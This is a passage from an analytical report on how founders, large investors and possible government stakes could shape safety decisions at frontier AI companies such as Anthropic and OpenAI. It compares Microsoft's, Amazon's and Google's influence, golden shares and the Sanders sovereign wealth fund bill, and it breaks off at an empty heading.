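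Since the listing, critics have focused more on the founders than on the investors. According to Protos, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they cannot change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Nobody outside the company chose the seven founders, and only the trust's directors can remove them from their jobs against their will. People who trust the founders may like this arrangement, but it gives the public no way to correct a mistake if the founders change their minds about safety, or if the three or four who remain in ten years are less careful than the original group.

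Fried and Reiter object instead that people in the trustees' position may do too much. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and find only three companies where these guardians could override investors whose interests conflicted sharply with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its "social mission" to independent directors who chose their own successors. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee would not get a new licence. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In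 2022, against the directors' wishes, it gave the licensee everything needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's board did similar damage in 2023: it nearly wiped out the investors, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start rivals. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's kill switch will deter its trustees from trying anything similar, and expect other companies that install guardians to copy the kill switch.

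Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, as the paper partly acknowledges. Unilever is also a very large company whose market value moves for many reasons, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. Even so, the comparison shows a real weakness in the idea of a guardian. A small group that answers to nobody can misjudge how others will react, and may lose what it was trying to protect if it chooses a confrontation badly. Anthropic's trustees have less room to make this mistake than OpenAI's directors had, because the trustees act through directors who must also consider shareholders.

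Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, because investors or founders could dismiss them for doing too much. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much, since competitors will take up any profitable business those companies give up for their missions.

Anthropic has defended each part of the structure. It calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times, which cited an early copy of the prospectus. This is a claim about the founders' character, which no share class can guarantee. Anthropic says the provisions for a future without the founders or the trust's share "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to KSL.

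Anthropic defended the override in 2023 by pointing to the trust's novelty. It wanted the arrangement to survive attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but thought such arrangements were rarely right on the first try. It also declined to recommend the trust as a model for other companies until it had seen how the trust worked. Novelty is a reasonable argument for an override in the early years, but it is less persuasive now that the trust has its majority, because the trust's opponents would most want to use the override in the first serious dispute.

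Anthropic's leaders have also presented the structure as a safeguard against a crisis like OpenAI's. During the five days in 2023 when Altman was out as OpenAI's CEO, investors and clients kept asking Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen there. He told them all that it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former policy adviser to OpenAI who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability had been a key aim of the design. But on whether Anthropic could have a crisis of its own, she said, "Yes, I think we could."

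## How have large private shareholders affected safety decisions?

Large shareholders have affected what frontier AI companies sell, whom they work with and whose computers they use. There is far less evidence that they have changed safety decisions, except at companies where the largest shareholder is also the chief executive. The biggest outside investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have little or no say over who sits on those companies' boards. Microsoft, Amazon and Google get most of their influence from contracts.

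### Microsoft at OpenAI

Microsoft owned about 24% of OpenAI in September 2026 but cannot appoint a director. Its agreements of 2019 and 2021 gave it the right to appoint one to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft could send a non-voting observer to the board from December 2023 until July 2024. The two companies also shared a director, Reid Hoffman, for more than three years, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission.

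The CMA opened its investigation after Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023. It later judged that Microsoft had influenced his return but had not driven it. British merger law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect another company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and still had a high degree of it, but did not have de facto control.

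Microsoft accepted that it had material influence over OpenAI. OpenAI at first denied this, but later told the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. Computing power was one source of pressure. While Microsoft was its exclusive supplier, OpenAI had trouble working with some companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a joint project with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The project did not go ahead, but the CMA removed too many confidential details from its decision for outsiders to tell whether Microsoft refused.

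These examples are all commercial because merger law concerns a company's behaviour in the market. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. The finding of material influence makes it plausible that Microsoft could press OpenAI over a six-week delay, but does not show that Microsoft has done so.

There is better evidence that Microsoft once bypassed a safety process. In 2022 it tested a version of Bing in India that used an early, unreleased form of OpenAI's GPT-4. The two companies had a joint safety board to review such deployments. When the test became public in 2024, Microsoft first denied the story, then acknowledged that the test had gone ahead without the board's review. Microsoft needed no votes to run the test because it had a licence to the technology and ran Bing itself.

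Microsoft's licence originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it. In principle, the board could deny Microsoft the most powerful systems by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. A 2023 agreement reportedly made such a declaration much harder by defining AGI as a system able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. Willison (2026) traces these changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

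In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI's board could no longer decide the question alone, but Microsoft did not gain the power to decide it either. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A declaration would therefore no longer end Microsoft's access to the models.

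Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems right, although Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI. If so, Microsoft has less reason to fight a declaration of AGI, and the nonprofit has lost a possible way to withdraw a dangerous system from its largest commercial partner.

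Microsoft's contracts may also have discouraged OpenAI from publishing model weights, a risky kind of release. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI was "now able" to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria, which implies that the earlier terms had restricted this. Microsoft presumably wanted to protect an exclusive licence, but the restriction would still have kept weights private.

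Microsoft's bargaining power has fallen since the CMA's decision. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over new computing capacity. OpenAI has been free to sell its products through any cloud company since April 2026, though they still generally have to ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which cites the final prospectus. Both figures are slightly lower than in the last filing before Anthropic set its share price. Asianet Newsable reported that Amazon could have held 23.8% by converting all its notes (loans that can turn into shares), but chose not to waive a cap on its ownership.

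Amazon and Google both hold non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic. Amazon has no board seat or observer, according to NDTV Profit. According to a New York Times report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Google had neither when court filings revealed its stake in 2025, and Anthropic had capped that stake at 15%.

| | Microsoft at OpenAI | Amazon at Anthropic | Google at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
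| Stake | About 24% (September 2026) | 14.6% (November 2026) | 13.4% (November 2026) |
| Power over the board | Cannot appoint directors; can join other shareholders in voting to remove them | None | None |
| Computing | Main cloud partner; OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services | Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 | Supplies cloud services and its own AI chips |
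| Rights to the models | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 | Sells access through its cloud | Sells access through its cloud |

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not even have material influence over Anthropic. Google had the right to consult Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Google's agreements to supply computing power and sell Anthropic's models were not exclusive. The CMA also searched the companies' internal documents for other kinds of influence and found none that met its test.

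That decision is now two years old, and Anthropic has since taken on far larger obligations to its suppliers. Outsiders may also know little about such arrangements. Google first obtained consultation rights under a private "side letter" in October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. At least one of the three partnerships gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff found that the cloud companies had used their rights to differing extents, but did not publish which company had which right or assess whether anyone had broken the law.

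The FTC report describes at least one partnership in which the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Such a term would allow the six-week delay, since the developer could hold the model back everywhere. But it would rule out the cautious compromise of releasing the model first only on the developer's own service, where its staff can watch for misuse, and later to the cloud company's customers.

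Anthropic also depends on its investors for customers. Amazon and Google brought in 47% of its sales in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic relies on a few partners that also build competing models, and it warned in the prospectus that this reliance could cause conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute".

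Anthropic's bills are large and mostly fixed. It can cancel its $110 billion Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it, and it must pay for capacity it doesn't use. Across all its contracts, about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to Zinner. That is roughly $8 billion every six weeks. This is not the cost of delaying a new model, because existing models keep earning money in the meantime. But bills of this size will make it harder for Anthropic to give up revenue.

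Amazon has also promised up to $15 billion of financing in three parts, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. Postponing a product release would not directly delay this money, but it could do so indirectly if lower sales made Anthropic add computing capacity more slowly.

A supplier's threat to withhold computing capacity is more credible if it can use that capacity elsewhere. One cloud company told its own managers that it could resell or use its infrastructure if its AI partner ran short of money, according to documents the FTC reviewed. So Amazon or Google could probably put real pressure on Anthropic when a contract came up for renewal. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them this way.

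### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the best-documented case of investors reacting to a costly position on AI safeguards. In late February, Dario Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models without restrictions (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). The Pentagon then decided to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

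Most of the investors' documented actions were private conversations. Anthropic came up when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side and also met Amodei. Two investment firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution.

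Some investors disliked Amodei's hard line, but they disagreed about how much damage it would do. The contract at stake was reportedly worth only about $200 million. The supply-chain label was a bigger worry because it could drive away other customers.

Amazon helped Anthropic in one way, through a trade association. On March 4, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote a letter expressing concern about the possible use of a supply-chain designation in a procurement dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). A company could agree with the letter and still think Anthropic's restrictions were a mistake.

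Reuters described investors as pushing to de-escalate the conflict, which could have meant asking Amodei to relax the restrictions, asking the Pentagon to back down, or asking both sides to argue less publicly. No investor was reported to have threatened to withhold money or computers from Anthropic. Amazon also had reasons to stay out of the conflict, since it sells cloud services to the Pentagon and relies on Anthropic as the largest user of its custom AI chips.

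The episode shows that large investors will approach a chief executive when a position on safeguards threatens their investments. It also suggests that their influence is limited, since they approached Amodei after he had refused and could not vote to replace him or most of the board.

### Musk and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are both chief executives and controlling shareholders. As chief executives, they can make safety decisions without using their shareholder votes, and their voting control prevents anyone else from dismissing them for a bad decision.

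Musk has used his position to speed up a release. On March 11, 2024, he announced that xAI would publish its Grok model that week. Six days later, xAI put the weights online for anyone to download and modify. It published the raw model, without the further training that developers use to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Grok was weaker than the best models of the time, so the danger was probably small, but nobody could have reversed the release if the danger had turned out to be large.

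A controlling shareholder could also make a company more cautious quickly. Musk, for example, could order a six-week delay at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and the other shareholders could not overrule him. But public safety then depends on one person's judgement. In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's ability to produce sexualised images of real people only after an outcry and objections from regulators in several countries.

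Zuckerberg has stopped a safety measure that his executives wanted. In 2019, Instagram temporarily banned camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and staff then proposed a permanent ban because they worried about young users' body image. Zuckerberg rejected the proposal in April 2020, according to a complaint that Massachusetts filed against Meta in 2023. He wrote that demand for the filters was clear and that he had seen no data showing harm. An executive who supported the ban replied that she would accept his decision but thought it was wrong given the risks. Meta denies the state's claims.

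The choice about the filters resembled the one about the delayed model, although the filters were not frontier AI. In both cases, employees had warned of a harm that they could not yet measure well, and a restriction would have made the product less popular. A chief executive with no shares could have made the same choice, but at a company with many small shareholders, the board could have dismissed that person later, or investors could have replaced the board. Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who sits on Meta's board.

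Other shareholders can end up paying for decisions they opposed. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares, so the other shareholders will bear more than $15 billion of the cost if Meta pays the full amount.

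### What other shareholders have asked for

Pension funds, index funds and small activist investors rarely have enough votes to choose directors, but they can vote on proposals at a company's annual meeting. These proposals are usually advisory, so a board may ignore one even if a majority supports it.

Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of misinformation produced with generative AI. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Amazon to create a board committee on AI. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft to report on how it obtains data for training AI.

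| Company and meeting | Proposal | Share of votes in favour | Estimated support outside the founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | About 21% | About 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | About 10% | About 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 17% | About 43% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 18% | About 37% |
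| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI training data | About 36% | About 36% |

The last column assumes that the founders voted against each proposal and that everyone else voted. Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes, so the other shareholders have about 40%. If 17% of all votes favoured the proposal, its supporters made up 17/40, or about 43%, of the outside vote. The true figure is higher if some outside shareholders did not vote. At Alphabet, the founders have about 51% of the votes and 18% of all votes favoured the proposal, so the same calculation gives 18/49, or about 37%. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had roughly 10% of its votes, too few to make much difference.

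Meta's 17% vote therefore considerably understates discontent among outside shareholders. They can do little there, because even a proposal they all supported would get only 40% of the vote.

But these proposals were requests for information or oversight, which cost a company little. None was a request to delay a model or to test it for dangerous abilities before release. A fund that wants a report on misinformation might well oppose a delay that costs $2 billion, so the votes are weak evidence of how shareholders would respond if safety measures were expensive.

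The largest fund managers have been especially reluctant to support shareholder proposals. BlackRock supported about 4% of environmental and social proposals worldwide in the year to June 2024, and Vanguard supported none in the United States that proxy season. Both argued that many of the proposals were too prescriptive or unnecessary. Fund managers may also have raised AI safety in their private talks with companies, but such talks leave little public evidence.

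Shareholders also find it harder now to get a proposal to a vote. Companies used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot. In November 2025, the staff said it would stop ruling on most of these requests for the coming season of annual meetings. Companies could then exclude more proposals on their own judgement, and shareholders who disagreed would have to sue.

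### Should diversified funds want more caution?

Many investors think the large funds should push harder. In the earlier example, the six-week delay cost a fund with 5% of every listed company $100 million but spared it $200 million of expected damage. This argument is often called "universal ownership", and its supporters think such funds should oppose any company that makes money by damaging the rest of the economy.

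That example left out a new model's benefits to the rest of the economy. Suppose six weeks' use of it would have been worth $3 billion to other listed companies, through faster programming or cheaper customer service. The delay then costs the fund another $150 million, and the fund would prefer the early release. A diversified owner considers more of a model's effects than Zuckerberg would, but that makes it more cautious only if the expected harm to its other holdings is greater than the benefit.

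Index fund managers may also have little reason to act. They earn a small percentage of the assets they manage, and would have to pay experts to judge whether a model was dangerous. If they persuaded a company to delay releasing it, most of the gain would go to their clients and to rival funds that hadn't paid for the experts. They might also offend a company whose employees' pensions they would like to manage.

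In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder tried to turn the diversified-owner argument into a legal duty. James McRitchie, who owned Meta stock in a diversified portfolio, sued Meta, Zuckerberg and other directors in Delaware. He argued that Meta increased its profits in ways that harmed the wider economy, which left most of its shareholders worse off because they lost more on their other investments than they gained on Meta. Zuckerberg had the opposite interest because his fortune was mostly in Meta stock.

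Judge Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He ruled that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company and do not have to protect the rest of their portfolios. If a choice makes Meta worth $2 billion more but costs its shareholders $10 billion elsewhere, Meta's directors may still make it. A duty to protect shareholders' whole portfolios would also have been hard to follow, since shareholders own different things and directors do not know what most of them hold.

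The ruling still lets directors be cautious when they think caution will benefit their own company in the long run. It also does not restrict how shareholders vote, so a fund may support a safety proposal purely to protect its other holdings. If the board refuses, the fund can try to replace the directors, but at Meta this cannot succeed without Zuckerberg's support.

The argument is legally stronger at a public-benefit corporation, because the people whose interests its directors must balance could include other businesses and their owners. A diversified fund could therefore ask Anthropic's board to consider damage to the fund's other holdings, and the board could lawfully delay a model to avoid it.

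## What kinds of stake could a government hold?

A government can restrain an AI company without owning any of it. In 2026 the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and later removed them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government*. Shares would give a government other powers, which depend much more on the terms of the stake than on its size. In 2025 the US government took nearly 10% of Intel and gave up almost all its freedom in voting those shares. The US president holds a single share of US Steel, which earns no money but lets him stop the company from closing a plant.

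### Passive shares and a warrant at Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay the chipmaker Intel about $8.9 billion. Most of the money was grants it had already promised under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. In return, Intel agreed to issue the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company.

Under the agreement described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the department must vote for the board's nominees and every proposal the board recommends, and against everything else. It may vote freely only when the law requires it, or when the vote concerns a breach of the agreement or a step that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government or its ability to keep the agreement. Intel also announced that the stake came with no board seat and no "governance or information rights".

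Under these terms, the government reliably supports Intel's management. If every shareholder votes, opponents of a board proposal need half of all the votes but can get them only from the other 90.1% of the shares, so they have to win more than 55% of those. If the government held shares in an AI company on the same terms, it would have to support the directors whether they ordered the six-week delay or cancelled it.

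The government also received five-year warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Intel may still sell the foundry, but the government could then buy shares below the market price, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel sold new stock at $95 a share in August 2026, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). At that price, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth nearly $23 billion.

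A government could attach the same kind of penalty to a safety promise. For example, it might be able to exercise its warrants in an AI company if the company released a model before outside testers had finished evaluating it. The company could still break the promise, but both sides would know the penalty in advance.

Issuing new shares dilutes a government's stake just as it dilutes other shareholders' stakes. Intel sold about 242 million shares in the August 2026 offering, which alone was enough to reduce a 9.9% stake to about 9.4%.

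### The Pentagon as shareholder and customer

The Defense Department's deal with MP Materials gave it influence mainly through contracts. MP was the only company producing rare earths from a mine in the United States, according to Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*. MP Materials (2025) signed the agreement on July 9, 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists its main terms:

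- $400 million of preferred stock, with up to $350 million more to follow
- a warrant to buy further shares
- a $150 million loan at a favourable interest rate
- a guaranteed minimum price for MP's main rare-earth product for ten years
- a ten-year agreement to buy magnets from a factory that MP planned to build

The preferred stock is convertible into ordinary stock. Together with the warrant, it gave the Pentagon an effective stake of about 15%, making the Pentagon MP's largest shareholder, according to the news site SAN. Even if the Pentagon sold all its shares, MP would still rely on it as a lender, a customer and the guarantor of its prices.

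A frontier AI company would be harder to influence this way. Anthropic's disputed Pentagon contract was tiny compared with the company's yearly computing bills. The government would have to become a far bigger customer before the threat of losing its business could determine whether a company releases a model.

### The US Steel golden share

The Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025. As a condition of the deal, the US government received one share of a new class, Class G, which carries no claim on profits and never expires. Fortune (2025) reported the main vetoes from a post by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Without the president's consent, US Steel may not:

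- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- change its name
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States
- close factories
- reincorporate abroad

The company's charter requires written consent from "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is in office, according to the clause quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. The White House insisted that the share belonged to whoever was president, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that names Trump. In a published letter, Trump chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the vetoes, and also used the share's right to appoint one director.

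The government used its golden share in US Steel within about three months. Trump stopped the company's plan to shut down a plant in Granite City, Illinois, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). An ordinary shareholder with 40% of US Steel could not have done that without first persuading the board.

Other countries use golden shares to protect defence companies. Brazil has one in the aircraft maker Embraer and Britain has one in BAE Systems, according to The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With “Golden Share”*.

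The vetoes at US Steel protect jobs and domestic production. If Congress copied them into the charter of an AI company, the president could keep its headquarters in San Francisco but could not delay the release of a dangerous model. The veto on closing facilities might even make it harder for the company to shut a data centre for safety reasons. To be useful in a safety tradeoff, a golden share would have to cover releases explicitly, as the OpenAI Foundation's approval right does.

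### Shares that come with board seats

After rescuing General Motors in 2009, the US Treasury owned about 61% of the company and helped choose its board. The Treasury promised to vote only on major questions, such as electing directors, and it sold its last shares in 2013. A government with a majority like that can direct a company through ordinary corporate procedure, though it has to wait for its directors to act.

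China has obtained board seats with far smaller holdings. In 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance that holds licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese apps. The state investor could name one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have taken similar 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba. Chinese government investments in AI companies often bring rights over decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

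The investor gets its board seat from the terms of its purchase, since one percent of the votes would never elect a director in a normal election. One director out of three can't outvote the other two, but that director hears about plans early, and the others know that the state can withdraw the licences the business needs. A US government director at an AI company would hear about plans just as early, but the other directors would have less to fear unless the government also had legal power over releases.

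### Funds that hold shares for the public

A government can also put its shares in a public fund that pays citizens. The usual American example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Each fund's rules determine whether elected politicians or an independent body votes its shares, or whether the votes go unused.

OpenAI proposed a national version on April 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Its Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open who would supply the money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory." The paper also calls for new safety institutions and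 regulation, but treats them separately from the fund.

Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that Sam Altman has suggested filling such a fund by having companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If companies issued new shares for this and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 28. If the shares carried votes, a small annual tax could therefore make the fund a controlling shareholder.

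Trump confirmed on June 5, 2026 that his administration was discussing stakes in AI companies. He described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", who would become "a partner". Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. The talks were about companies giving up stock voluntarily, and Anthropic was reportedly not involved, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026).

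In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5% stake. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and other American developers to contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. OpenAI's 5% was worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation of $852 billion, and would be worth about $62 billion at the $1.25 trillion reported in November. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought the offer was a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

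Nobody has published voting terms for any of these three ideas, and none of them is known to include a safety condition.

### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more forceful plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. Companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI or advanced robotics would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that he wanted to give the public the power to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments in AI.

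The companies would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each would own half as much of the company. Microsoft's 24% of OpenAI would become 12%. Whenever the company later issued stock, even to employees, it would owe the fund an equal amount, so dilution would never reduce the fund's stake below half.

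A commission of seven people would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and none could own stock in the companies. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

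The commission would pursue five goals, including public safety, worker welfare and financial solvency, and would elect as many directors as its shares allowed. Those directors could put the goals ahead of the company's profits. The bill expressly overrides any fiduciary duty that conflicts with their doing so, including a public-benefit corporation's duty to balance interests, and protects them from lawsuits for it. Even at an ordinary corporation, one of these directors could openly vote for the six-week delay purely to protect the public. But the bill does not rank the goals, so the same director could vote for an early release to keep the company solvent.

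The commission could not use its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct. That might stop it from getting OpenAI and Anthropic to delay similar models together, even though neither company would lose customers to the other during a joint delay.

**Money.** Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). That would take 5% of the fund's value, or $350 billion, each year. Sanders expects company dividends to cover it but concedes that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Anthropic alone, valued at $1.75 trillion, would have to pay the fund about $44 billion a year.

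**Separation.** Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft would have 90 days to split their AI operations from their other businesses. The same provision would bar an AI company from sharing a director with any entity that is not a large AI company. Read literally, this would force Vas Narasimhan to choose between running Novartis and sitting on Anthropic's board, and would end the overlap between the boards of OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. The bill's drafters may not have intended either result.

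| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would vote | Safety terms | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Not stated | None for the fund | Discussion paper |
| Trump's public "partner" idea | AI companies, by donating stock | Not stated | None stated | No terms made public |
| OpenAI's reported 5% offer | OpenAI, and its rivals if they agreed | Not stated | None reported | No agreement made public |
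| Sanders bill | Existing shareholders, through dilution | The seven-member commission | Public safety is one of five goals | In committee; expires in early January 2027 |

### What could 5% or 50% decide?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors through its Class N shares, so the government could not appoint any, whether it held 5% or 50% of the ordinary stock.

A 5% holder would have little power over OpenAI, but it would own enough stock to sue alone over the directors' duty to balance interests, even while the company remains private.

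With 50% of the ordinary stock, the government could block mergers, which need more than half of the votes. It could also stop other investors from removing a director, which takes two-thirds. To remove a director, the government would need holders of a third of the remaining shares to vote with it, and the Foundation would choose the replacement.

At Anthropic, the answer depends on which stock the government receives. Class N shares, like those Amazon and Google hold, would give it no vote for directors. The Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, so the government's part of that vote would be:

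- with 5% of Class A: 0.05 × 49.9% = about 2.5%
- with 50% of Class A: 0.50 × 49.9% = about 25%

Neither stake would let the government outvote the founders' Class F share, and the trust's Class T share would still elect most of the board. Owning half of Class A would matter in two unusual situations. The government could block a charter change that would harm the rights of Class A, because Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on such changes. And if the founders deadlocked, their votes would generally split the way the Class A votes did, which would double the government's influence.

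So a government could own half of the ordinary voting stock at either company and still be unable to order the delay or elect one director who would.

The Sanders bill would get around these barriers because it requires companies to hand over half their stock "by class of interest" and to ignore any charter provision that would prevent the transfer. Read literally, it would give the fund half of OpenAI's Class N shares. The Foundation could then no longer appoint or replace a director without the fund's agreement.

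Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The two Class F shares cannot each have 50.1% of the vote, so presumably they would split it. The fund would then hold half of the 50.1% and half of the other 49.9%, or exactly 50% of the general vote. Some small shareholders never vote, so the fund would usually win the three board seats that the trust does not fill.

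The fund and the trust would have equal power over the other four seats. If they disagreed, the sitting directors would stay, since Delaware directors serve until they are replaced. A court could eventually appoint a custodian to break the deadlock. The fund would gain a large say over Anthropic, partly at the expense of the trust. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60% of its stock instead, and the fund would then control every class of stock outright.

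### Why 1% with a veto can outweigh 49.9%

A shareholder has power over a decision only if its choice can change the result. Suppose a government bought all of Anthropic's Class A stock. If the founders always voted together, their 50.1% of the votes would decide every result, whatever the government did with its 49.9%. Voting theorists call a voter whose vote can never change the result a "dummy". A shareholder with a veto does have power, because it can block a decision that all the others support.

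Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion has a board that has voted to release the model without the six-week delay. One government owns 10%, worth $100 billion, on Intel's terms. It has no veto and would have to support the board in any shareholder vote on the question. Another government owns 1%, worth $10 billion, with a golden share that covers releases. It refuses consent, so the release is delayed. The delay costs the company $2 billion, of which the second government bears $20 million, while the first would have borne $200 million.

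The second government could also demand more tests or more safety staff in return for its consent. To use its veto well, it would need a right to see test results, which Intel's terms would not provide.

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks control is the best reason for a government to own part of an AI company. The Sanders bill draws on an academic proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah objects that their proposal offers only limited governance rights and no golden share. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so a government that wanted money would have to keep selling its stock and would lose votes with each sale. A golden share would let the government keep a veto even after it had sold all its other shares.

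### Does Congress have to act?

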